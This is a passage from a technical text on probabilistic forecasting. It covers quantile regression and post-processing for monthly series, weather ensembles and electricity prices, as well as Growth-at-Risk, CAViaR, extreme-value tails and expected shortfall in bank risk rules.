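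LEAR failed partly because it lacked gas prices and data on spare generating capacity, which the other two models had. It received only past prices and forecasts of demand and renewable output, and post-processing could not make up for the missing information. Conformal correction, which moves every interval by the same amount, also helped the network little, raising its coverage of the hours above £200 from 12% to 19%.

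### Fourteen thousand monthly series

Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors*, tested post-processing on series of a few hundred monthly figures, which is what many businesses have instead of the long hourly records that electricity markets produce. They took 14,407 monthly series from the 2018 M4 forecasting competition, cut each to its last 324 months, and used the final 12 months as the test. They forecast each of those 12 months from 1 to 12 months ahead, for a total of about 2 million forecasts per method.

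The point forecasts came from three standard models in a popular R package. Theta combines a linear trend with exponential smoothing, and the others were exponential smoothing itself and ARIMA. The package also gives each forecast a normal distribution by default, and these distributions were the benchmark. Zaborowski and colleagues compared four ways of replacing them:

- Historical simulation adds quantiles of the past errors to the point forecast.
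- Conformal prediction does the same with absolute errors, so its intervals are symmetric.
- Quantile regression uses the point forecast as its only covariate.
- GARCH, a model from finance, lets the variance of the errors depend on recent errors and assumes a normal distribution.

They ran each method on both in-sample and out-of-sample errors. In-sample errors are the differences between the model's fitted values and the data it was fitted to, so they require no extra fitting. Out-of-sample errors come from one-month-ahead forecasts made using only earlier data, which requires refitting the model at every past month. Textbooks usually prefer out-of-sample errors because a model tends to fit its training data too closely.

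Both kinds of error are for forecasts one month ahead, so the study widens the distribution for longer horizons. It multiplies each quantile's distance from the median by a ratio of standard deviations taken from the forecasting model. If the median for six months ahead is 100, the unadjusted 0.9-quantile is 110 and the ratio is 1.5, the final 0.9-quantile is 115.

The table gives the average reduction in CRPS compared with the default distributions, first with in-sample and then with out-of-sample errors. The last column gives the computing time for the in-sample version.

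| Method | Theta | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA | Time per series |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantile regression | 4.59% / 3.48% | 0.52% / 2.30% | 4.53% / 3.91% | 0.12 seconds |
| Historical simulation | 3.10% / 2.58% | 3.25% / 1.76% | 3.52% / 3.15% | 0.0002 seconds |
| Conformal prediction | 2.56% / 2.33% | 3.14% / 1.79% | 3.67% / 3.37% | 0.0002 seconds |
| GARCH | 2.08% / 1.15% | 0.21% / 0.02% | 2.67% / 1.78% | 0.0022 seconds |

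Every method improved on the default distributions on average, but by less than 5%. Quantile regression was the best method for Theta and ARIMA. For exponential smoothing, the two simplest methods did best, and in-sample quantile regression made almost no improvement. Quantile regression with exponential smoothing was also the only one of the 12 combinations in which out-of-sample errors worked better than in-sample errors.

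The best method for exponential smoothing also changed with the horizon. Out-of-sample GARCH ranked first at one month ahead, out-of-sample quantile regression at three months, conformal prediction at six, and historical simulation at nine and twelve. For Theta, in-sample quantile regression ranked first at all 12 horizons. Only in-sample historical simulation and out-of-sample quantile regression ranked significantly better than the benchmark for all three models, so they are the safer choices for a forecaster who cannot test several methods.

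Quantile regression took about 600 times as long as the simple methods because it solves a linear program for each of 99 quantile levels, but it still needed only half an hour for all 14,407 series on one processor thread. Reconstructing past forecasts took much longer. With ARIMA, it took 3.3 minutes per series, or about 33 days for the whole collection. A firm that has stored its old forecasts can skip this step.

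The in-sample versions used 72 more months of data per series, since the first out-of-sample forecast needs six years of history. This gave them an advantage unrelated to the type of error. The results for longer horizons also depend on the widening step, which comes from the forecasting model. The series were also long, with 27 years of monthly data, and Zaborowski and colleagues expect smaller gains for quarterly and yearly series, which have fewer observations.

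### Correcting weather ensembles

Weather services estimate uncertainty by running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The resulting forecasts, called an ensemble, are often too close together. Each forecast also describes a whole square of the model's grid, whereas a weather station measures the wind at one spot, perhaps behind a hill. Post-processing can correct both problems if the forecaster has past ensembles and the observations that followed.

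Petra Friederichs and Andreas Hense applied quantile regression to extreme rainfall in 2007. John Bjørnar Bremnes developed a version for ensembles in 2019, using smooth curves with constrained shapes, and replaced the curves with a neural network in 2020. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* uses an approach similar to the 2019 one to compare two 50-member ensembles from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, one from its physics-based model and one from an AI model that runs ten times faster and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

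The study covers wind speed forecasts 1 to 15 days ahead at 9,246 stations worldwide, from July to November 2025. Its quantile regression uses the ensemble's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles as covariates, with a spline for each so that its effect can be nonlinear. The model predicts the logarithm of wind speed, so the quantiles are never negative when converted back to speeds. It is compared with ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which assumes a normal distribution cut off at zero, with location and variance that depend on the ensemble's mean and variance.

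The study trained both methods on the latest 60 days. EMOS has only four parameters, so it was fitted to each station separately. Quantile regression has many more, too many to estimate from 60 days at one station, so the study sorted the stations into 100 groups with similar winds and forecast errors. This gives each regression about 5,500 cases but loses some of the differences between stations in the same group.

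Before correction, both ensembles had a worse CRPS than climatology, a forecast made of each station's latest 50 observations. After correction by either method, both beat climatology significantly up to 11 days ahead. For the 0.9- and 0.95-quantiles one day ahead, the pinball loss was more than 30% below climatology's. Correction also removed most of the difference between the models. The raw AI ensemble's CRPS was around 4% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. After correction, the gap was significant mainly at the shortest horizons.

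EMOS had a better CRPS than quantile regression up to seven days ahead, though the difference was significant only for the first three or four days. Quantile regression had better coverage and was significantly better at the 0.05-quantile at every horizon and at the 0.95-quantile beyond a week. It is therefore the better choice for warning of strong winds ten days ahead, but EMOS is better for an overall forecast for tomorrow. The test lasted 79 days between September and November, so the ranking could differ in other seasons.

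### Short records, new regimes and near-identical forecasts

Post-processing often has less data than it seems to. A year of hourly prices has 8,760 observations, but forecasters usually fit each hour of the day separately, which leaves 365 per fit. Bai and colleagues' formula for the shortfall in coverage implies that a nominal 80% interval from QRA with four forecasts and 364 days of data contains about 79% of new outcomes. Coverage falls to about 75% with 25 forecasts and the same 364 days, and to about 69% with four forecasts and only 28 days. *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions* (2024) also notes that QRA gets worse with more than a few forecasts and that its intervals tend to be too narrow. In a study of Nordic prices that Agrawal and O'Sullivan review, QRA's 90% intervals covered 80.9% of outcomes. In the wind study, a 30-day window made the models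 unstable beyond ten days ahead.

A longer window helps only while the past resembles the future. If forecast errors are normally distributed and their standard deviation suddenly doubles, an 80% interval based on the old errors covers only 48% of outcomes. Three months later, half of a 182-day window still comes from the calm period, and coverage has recovered only to about 66%. Electricity markets change this quickly. The number of British hours with prices above £200 rose from 30 in 2024 to 52 in 2025, and on 2 July 2023 a German price fell to −€500, the lowest the market allows. Lipiecki and colleagues avoid choosing one window by averaging the distributions from windows of 28, 56, 91 and 182 days.

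The forecasting model can change too. The European Centre upgraded both of its weather models in May 2026, and a regression trained on the old versions reflects their errors. To retrain it, users have to wait for new data or ask the weather service to rerun the new versions on past dates.

When two models' forecasts are highly correlated, it is hard to estimate their coefficients separately, and the fit can give one a large positive weight and the other a large negative one. For example, the fitted 0.9-quantile might be 10 + 8A − 7B, where A and B are the two forecasts. When both are 50, this gives a sensible 60. When A is 51 and B is 49, it gives 75, although the average forecast has not changed.

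Forecasters have several remedies:

- They can average the forecasts first and use the average as the only covariate. This was more accurate than separate forecasts for Lipiecki and colleagues but slightly less accurate for Marcjasz and colleagues.
- They can add a lasso penalty, which drops some forecasts altogether.
- They can replace a large pool with a few principal components, which are weighted sums that capture most of its variation. Maciejowska, Nowotarski and Weron (2016) did this for British prices. Their 90% intervals covered 86.8% of outcomes, and their interval score was 25.11, against 25.40 for ordinary QRA.
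- They can require that a higher point forecast never lowers a quantile, which in a linear formula rules out negative weights such as the −7.

Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025), in *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts*, tested the last remedy in a deliberately hard case, with 25 forecasts from neural networks that differed only through the randomness of training. Over five years of German prices, the constrained version had better coverage and a better CRPS than plain QRA, the lasso version and conformal prediction. It needs no tuning, and the constraint makes the linear program simpler to solve. However, it cannot add information, and the 25 networks have the same weaknesses, whereas the British combination gained from models that failed in different hours.

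## Can quantile regression forecast recessions and market losses?

Economists use quantile regression to estimate how bad next year could be for a country's economy, in a method called Growth-at-Risk. It forecasts a low quantile of growth in gross domestic product (GDP), usually the 0.05-quantile. If that quantile is −2%, there is a 5% chance that growth will be −2% or worse. These forecasts are hard to check because economists have only a few hundred quarters of data and a handful of recessions. Electricity traders, by comparison, can test a method against thousands of past hours.

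The approach comes from *Vulnerable Growth*, which Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2016) wrote as a staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the *American Economic Review* published in its 2019 version. They used two covariates, current GDP growth and the National Financial Conditions Index. The Chicago Fed computes this index weekly from 105 measures of risk, credit and leverage, and a positive value means that borrowing is harder or more expensive than average. The forecast takes two steps:

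1. Fit a linear quantile regression at each of the levels 0.05, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.95:
   τ-quantile of future growth = α(τ) + β(τ) × current growth + γ(τ) × financial conditions.
2. Find the skewed t-distribution whose quantiles at these levels are closest to the fitted ones.

The skewed t-distribution has four parameters, for location, scale, tail heaviness and skewness, so it can usually match all four quantiles. The economist can then use it to calculate any other quantile or the probability of negative growth.

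In US data from 1973 to 2015, γ was large and negative at low quantile levels and close to zero at high ones, so when financial conditions tightened, the lower quantiles of future growth fell a long way and the upper ones barely moved. The coefficient on current growth was about the same at every level.

The upper quantiles are stable because tighter conditions lower the median but also widen the distribution, and the two effects cancel there. Suppose growth is normally distributed with a median of 3% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and tighter conditions change these to 1.4% and 2.5 points. The 0.95-quantile stays at 5.5%, while the 0.05-quantile falls from 0.5% to −2.7%.

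Adrian and his co-authors also tested the model on the period from 1993, refitting it each quarter on earlier data only. The resulting quantiles were almost identical to those fitted on the full sample, even though the early fits used no data from the financial crisis of 2007–09. The forecasts were often more accurate than forecasts based on current growth alone, and rarely less accurate. However, the test used revised data that nobody had at the time.

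### The case against Growth-at-Risk

Current growth alone is an easy benchmark to beat, because forecasters also have monthly figures, such as those for employment, production and housing. In *When Is Growth at Risk?*, Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020) used a harder benchmark. They condensed a large monthly database into a global factor, which captures what all the series have in common, and a financial factor, which captures what remains in the financial series. They then used the same two-step method to make out-of-sample forecasts for 1984 to 2019.

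Adding the financial factor hardly changed the accuracy of the forecast distributions one quarter or four quarters ahead. None of the models predicted the recession that began in early 2008. The forecast distribution widened only after credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, jumped in the fourth quarter of that year.

Plagborg-Møller and colleagues also found that, even with the right model and the full sample, only the mean of the changing distribution could be estimated well. The probability of a recession varied a lot over time, but almost entirely because the mean moved. The expected shortfall, here the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, stayed at a nearly constant distance from the mean. The estimates for 12 other advanced economies were similarly imprecise. In early 2020, financial variables showed the direction of the pandemic downturn sooner, but no model came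 close to predicting its depth.

Both sets of results can be right because the financial conditions index rises and falls with the real economy. The index therefore looks informative when added to GDP growth alone, but much less so when added to a summary of all the monthly data.

A second objection is that quantile regression may be unnecessary. In *Backtesting global Growth-at-Risk*, Brownlees and Souza (2021) compared it with GARCH models, which forecast a changing variance, for 24 countries. The two performed similarly out of sample, and the simple GARCH(1,1) was, if anything, more accurate. Adrian and his co-authors had found that a model with a normal distribution, whose mean and variance depend on the two covariates, also reproduces the stable upper quantiles and the moving lower ones, though it forecast slightly worse than their two-step method in their tests. The asymmetry is therefore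 a fairly robust feature of US data but weak evidence for quantile regression in particular.

### Replies and newer results

One reply is that financial conditions improve forecasts of the lower tail, as the theory predicts, and that a score for the whole distribution hides this. Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026), in *Reading the Room with AI*, provide the most direct evidence. Their benchmark is a quantile regression on current growth and 123 public economic series, with a penalty on large coefficients. They forecast average growth over the following four quarters, for 70 periods ending between late 2008 and early 2026, and measured how much each added variable lowered the pinball loss.

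| Variable added | All levels | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial conditions index | 0.7% | 16.1% | −3.9% | −2.7% |
| Hidden disagreement at the Fed | 4.1% | 0.0% | 5.6% | 4.3% |
| Hidden disagreement, with financial conditions already included | 5.9% | 4.5% | 8.3% | 1.1% |

The financial index cut the forecast loss at the low quantiles by 16% but made the forecasts at the other quantiles worse, so the average loss over all quantiles was nearly unchanged. Since each quantile has its own regression, an economist can use the index only for the low ones.

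The second variable is an index of disagreement among the Fed's interest-rate setters. A language model trained on formal dissents scores the minutes of each meeting for disagreement that does not appear in the vote. When the score was high, growth tended to be higher than the public data implied. Adding the index improved forecasts of the middle of the distribution more than the tail, but at the 0.05 level, which Growth-at-Risk normally uses, it made the forecast 1.3% worse.

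The 70 periods overlap, and Ortiz and Rodrigo estimate that they are worth about 20 independent observations. The periods also begin in the financial crisis and include the pandemic, so a few quarters could account for much of the 16%. Ortiz and Rodrigo fixed their main tests of the disagreement index before generating any forecasts, which makes that result more credible than most in this literature.

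Another reply addresses data revisions. The Chicago Fed re-estimates its index as new figures arrive, so today's value for 2007 reflects information from later years. Aaron Amburgey and Michael McCracken reconstructed the index as it would have looked at each past date. Their 2023 article largely confirmed the earlier findings, and the reconstructed index improved forecasts in the run-up to recessions. In *Growth-at-Risk is Investment-at-Risk* (2023), they attribute the bad outcomes signaled by financial conditions mainly to falls in investment.

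Economists still disagree about whether the shape of the distribution changes or only its centre and width. Delle Monache, De Polis and Petrella, in *Modeling and Forecasting Macroeconomic Downside Risk*, find that US growth forecasts become skewed towards bad outcomes before and during recessions, often after financial conditions worsen. Reichlin, Ricco and Hasenzagl, in *Financial Variables as Predictors of Real Growth Vulnerability*, find that credit spreads give little advance warning, but that the debt of households and non-financial firms gives an early signal for the lower quantile.

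The second step of the method also has problems. *Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk* (2025) simulated samples of 150 and 300 observations from skewed t-distributions, which should favour the usual procedure. The procedure's estimates were still further from the true quantiles at more extreme levels.

Institutions still use the method. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2025) stated in a section heading that financial conditions had eased but the Growth-at-Risk metric "Remains Elevated". In July 2026 the Federal Reserve Board issued *Transmission Growth-at-Risk* (Ma, Stebunovs and Temesvary, 2026), a staff paper on how financial vulnerabilities abroad affect the outlook for US growth. Part of the method's appeal is that it can show a trade-off over time. Estimates for 11 advanced economies suggest that loose financial conditions lower the risk to growth in the near term and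 raise it later, especially when credit is growing fast. Such a measure can be useful for deciding how much capital banks should hold, even if it cannot predict when the next recession will start.

### Value-at-risk

Banks face the same kind of problem every day with their own portfolios, and they have far more data. Value-at-risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio has a stated small probability of exceeding. If the one-day 1% VaR is 2.5% of the portfolio's value, the day's return has a 1% chance of being below −2.5%. VaR is therefore the 0.01-quantile of the return with its sign reversed. (Banks often call this the 99% VaR.)

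The simplest estimate of VaR is a quantile of recent returns. Over a year of about 250 trading days, the 1% VaR is roughly the third-worst loss. This estimate reacts slowly, because one turbulent week in a calm year hardly changes it. Since large price moves come in clusters, so do breaches, which are days when the loss exceeds the VaR. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report Online Annex* (2026) gives a current example from the basis trade, in which investors borrow to profit from small price gaps between US government bonds and bond futures. VaR for the trade's weekly returns had become larger and more volatile, and returns had breached it more often.

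### CAViaR

In 2004 Robert Engle and Simone Manganelli proposed a quantile regression in which today's VaR depends on yesterday's. They called it CAViaR, for conditional autoregressive value at risk. One of their four specifications is

VaR today = β₀ + β₁ × VaR yesterday + β₂ × |return yesterday|.

Suppose β₀ is 0.2, β₁ is 0.87 and β₂ is 0.38, which are close to their estimates for the 1% VaR of the S&P 500 share index, with returns in percent. If yesterday's VaR was 2.5% and the market fell by 4%, today's VaR is

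0.2 + 0.87 × 2.5 + 0.38 × 4 = 3.9%.

If the market had moved by only 0.5%, today's VaR would have been 2.6%. The difference shrinks by 13% each trading day, so about half remains after five.

Yesterday's VaR summarizes all earlier returns. Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly gives yesterday's move a weight of 0.38, the move two days ago 0.33, the move three days ago 0.29, and so on. An ordinary quantile regression would need a separate coefficient for each of those days.

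The forecaster still estimates the coefficients by minimising the pinball loss. But each day's VaR now depends on the coefficients through the VaRs of all the previous days, so the problem is no longer a linear program and can have several local minima. Engle and Manganelli started their search from thousands of random points and kept the best result.

This specification treats a 4% gain like a 4% loss, but another version has separate coefficients for gains and losses. For the S&P 500 at the 1% level, losses raised the next day's VaR a lot and gains had almost no effect.

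### Backtesting CAViaR

A VaR model can have the right number of breaches and still forecast poorly, so Engle and Manganelli's dynamic quantile test also checks whether the breaches were predictable. It gives each day a value of 0.99 if the loss exceeded the 1% VaR and −0.01 if it did not, then regresses each day's value on the values from recent days and on that day's VaR. If the model is right, the coefficients should differ from zero only by chance.

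Engle and Manganelli used 3,392 daily observations from 1986 to 1999 for General Motors, IBM and the S&P 500, and kept the last 500 for testing. A correct 1% VaR should have about five breaches in 500 days. The specification above had seven for General Motors, eight for IBM and nine for the S&P 500. A correct model would have nine or more about 7% of the time. The dynamic quantile test gave no evidence against the General Motors forecasts but some evidence against the other two. Different specifications did best at the 1% and 5% levels, which they took as a sign that the far tail behaves differently from the rest of the distribution. A GARCH model cannot capture that difference because it derives every quantile from one variance equation.

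In 2006 Keith Kuester, Stefan Mittnik and Marc Paolella got less favorable results from a longer test, which compared VaR methods on more than 30 years of daily Nasdaq Composite returns. Most methods performed inadequately, including the original CAViaR models, although an extension of one of them did better. The best method overall combined a GARCH model with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the tails of distributions.

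### Too few days in the tail

Estimating a 1% quantile as precisely as the mean takes about 14 times as many observations, even with normally distributed data. Daily share returns have heavier tails and are often approximated by a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, for which the factor is about 94.

The usual standard errors also become unreliable. Victor Chernozhukov showed in 2005 that quantile regression coefficients are approximately normal in large samples only if the number of observations beyond the quantile keeps growing. If that number stays small, the estimates follow a different, usually skewed distribution. As a rule of thumb, he and Iván Fernández-Val later suggested distrusting the normal approximation when there are fewer than about 15 to 20 observations beyond the quantile for each coefficient. The 2,892 days in Engle and Manganelli's estimation sample give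 about ten per coefficient at the 1% level. A Growth-at-Risk regression with about 170 quarters and three coefficients has about three per coefficient at the 5% level, and these observations come from a few recessions.

Extreme-value theory replaces the missing observations with an assumption about the tail. Beyond a high enough threshold, the excess losses of most common distributions approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which has a scale σ and a shape ξ. The exponential tail used earlier to extend forecasts beyond the 0.9 level is the case ξ = 0, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail. If u is the loss that the portfolio exceeds with probability p₀, the loss it exceeds with a smaller probability p is

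u + (σ/ξ) × ((p₀/p)^ξ − 1).

Suppose the 5% VaR is 2% and σ is 0.8.

| Shape ξ | 1% VaR | 0.1% VaR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 8.0% |
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The tail's shape matters little at the 1% level, but at 0.1% it doubles the estimated loss. A sample of 1,000 days has only 50 losses beyond the 5% VaR from which to estimate the shape, so the estimate of a once-in-four-years loss depends heavily on a poorly known shape. This estimate is still better than the plain sample quantile, which can never exceed the worst day on record.

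In the method that performed best in the Nasdaq comparison, the forecaster divides each return by the GARCH forecast of that day's volatility, fits the Pareto tail to the scaled returns, and multiplies the tail quantile by tomorrow's forecast volatility. The volatility model accounts for volatility clustering, so the forecaster can use returns from all past days to fit a single tail.

Olivier Pasche and Sebastian Engelke (2024) let the tail depend on covariates. One neural network estimates a moderately high quantile, where data are still plentiful. A second network estimates σ and ξ for the excesses above that quantile, and the formula uses them to extrapolate further into the tail. They used the method to forecast flood risk one day ahead on the Aare river in Switzerland, from measurements at several places. Its estimate of an extreme flood level changes with current conditions, whereas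 a traditional analysis gives one fixed level. Even so, Besher and colleagues list rare extremes among the unresolved problems of probabilistic forecasting.

### Expected shortfall

VaR does not measure how large losses can be when they exceed it. Two portfolios can both have a 1% VaR of 3% even if one loses 4% on its worst days and the other loses 40%. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, is higher for the second. It equals the average of the VaR over all probabilities below 1%.

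As with the variance, no score can target expected shortfall on its own, because mixing two distributions with the same expected shortfall can produce a different one. Suppose expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 10% of cases. Portfolio A always loses 10 million euros, so its expected shortfall is 10 million. Portfolio B loses 20 million with probability 5% and otherwise nothing. Half of its worst 10% of cases are losses of 20 million and half are zero, so its expected shortfall is also 10 million. If a coin toss decides between the portfolios, the loss is 20 million with probability 2.5% and 10 million with probability 50%, so the worst 10% of cases average 12.5 million. But any score that makes 10 million the best forecast for each portfolio also makes it the best forecast for the coin toss.

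In 2016 Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel proved that a score can be strictly consistent for VaR and expected shortfall together. To see how this works, let v be the VaR forecast, L the loss and α the tail probability, and consider

M = v + (L − v)/α if L is above v, and M = v otherwise.

M equals L plus 1/α times the pinball loss of v at level 1 − α. The forecast does not affect L, so the expected value of M is lowest when v is the true VaR. That lowest value is the expected shortfall, because it adds to the VaR the average excess over the worst α of cases. A forecast e of the expected shortfall can then enter through the score

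M/e + ln(e).

If M has a mean of m, the expected score is m/e + ln(e), which is lowest at e = m. The forecaster therefore gets the lowest expected score by reporting the true VaR, which minimizes m, and the true expected shortfall. In the coin-toss example with a VaR forecast of 10, m is 12.5. The expected score is 3.53 for the correct shortfall forecast of 12.5 and 3.55 for a shortfall forecast of 10. This version of the score requires a positive expected shortfall. Fissler and Ziegel describe a family of other versions.

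A bank can use such a score to fit both quantities at once, for example by adding an equation for the shortfall to a CAViaR model. But a bad VaR forecast can make the shortfall forecast scored with it look bad.

In 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, decided to base capital for trading losses on expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% of cases instead of the 1% VaR. The two measures are almost identical for normally distributed returns, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations, but expected shortfall is 11% higher than VaR for the Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Banks with heavier-tailed portfolios therefore need more capital under the new rule.

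The Basel rules still test banks' models by counting breaches of the 1% VaR over about 250 days. An accurate model would have 2.5 breaches on average, and up to four bring no penalty. A bank whose losses exceed its VaR on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, still has about a 44% chance of avoiding a penalty.
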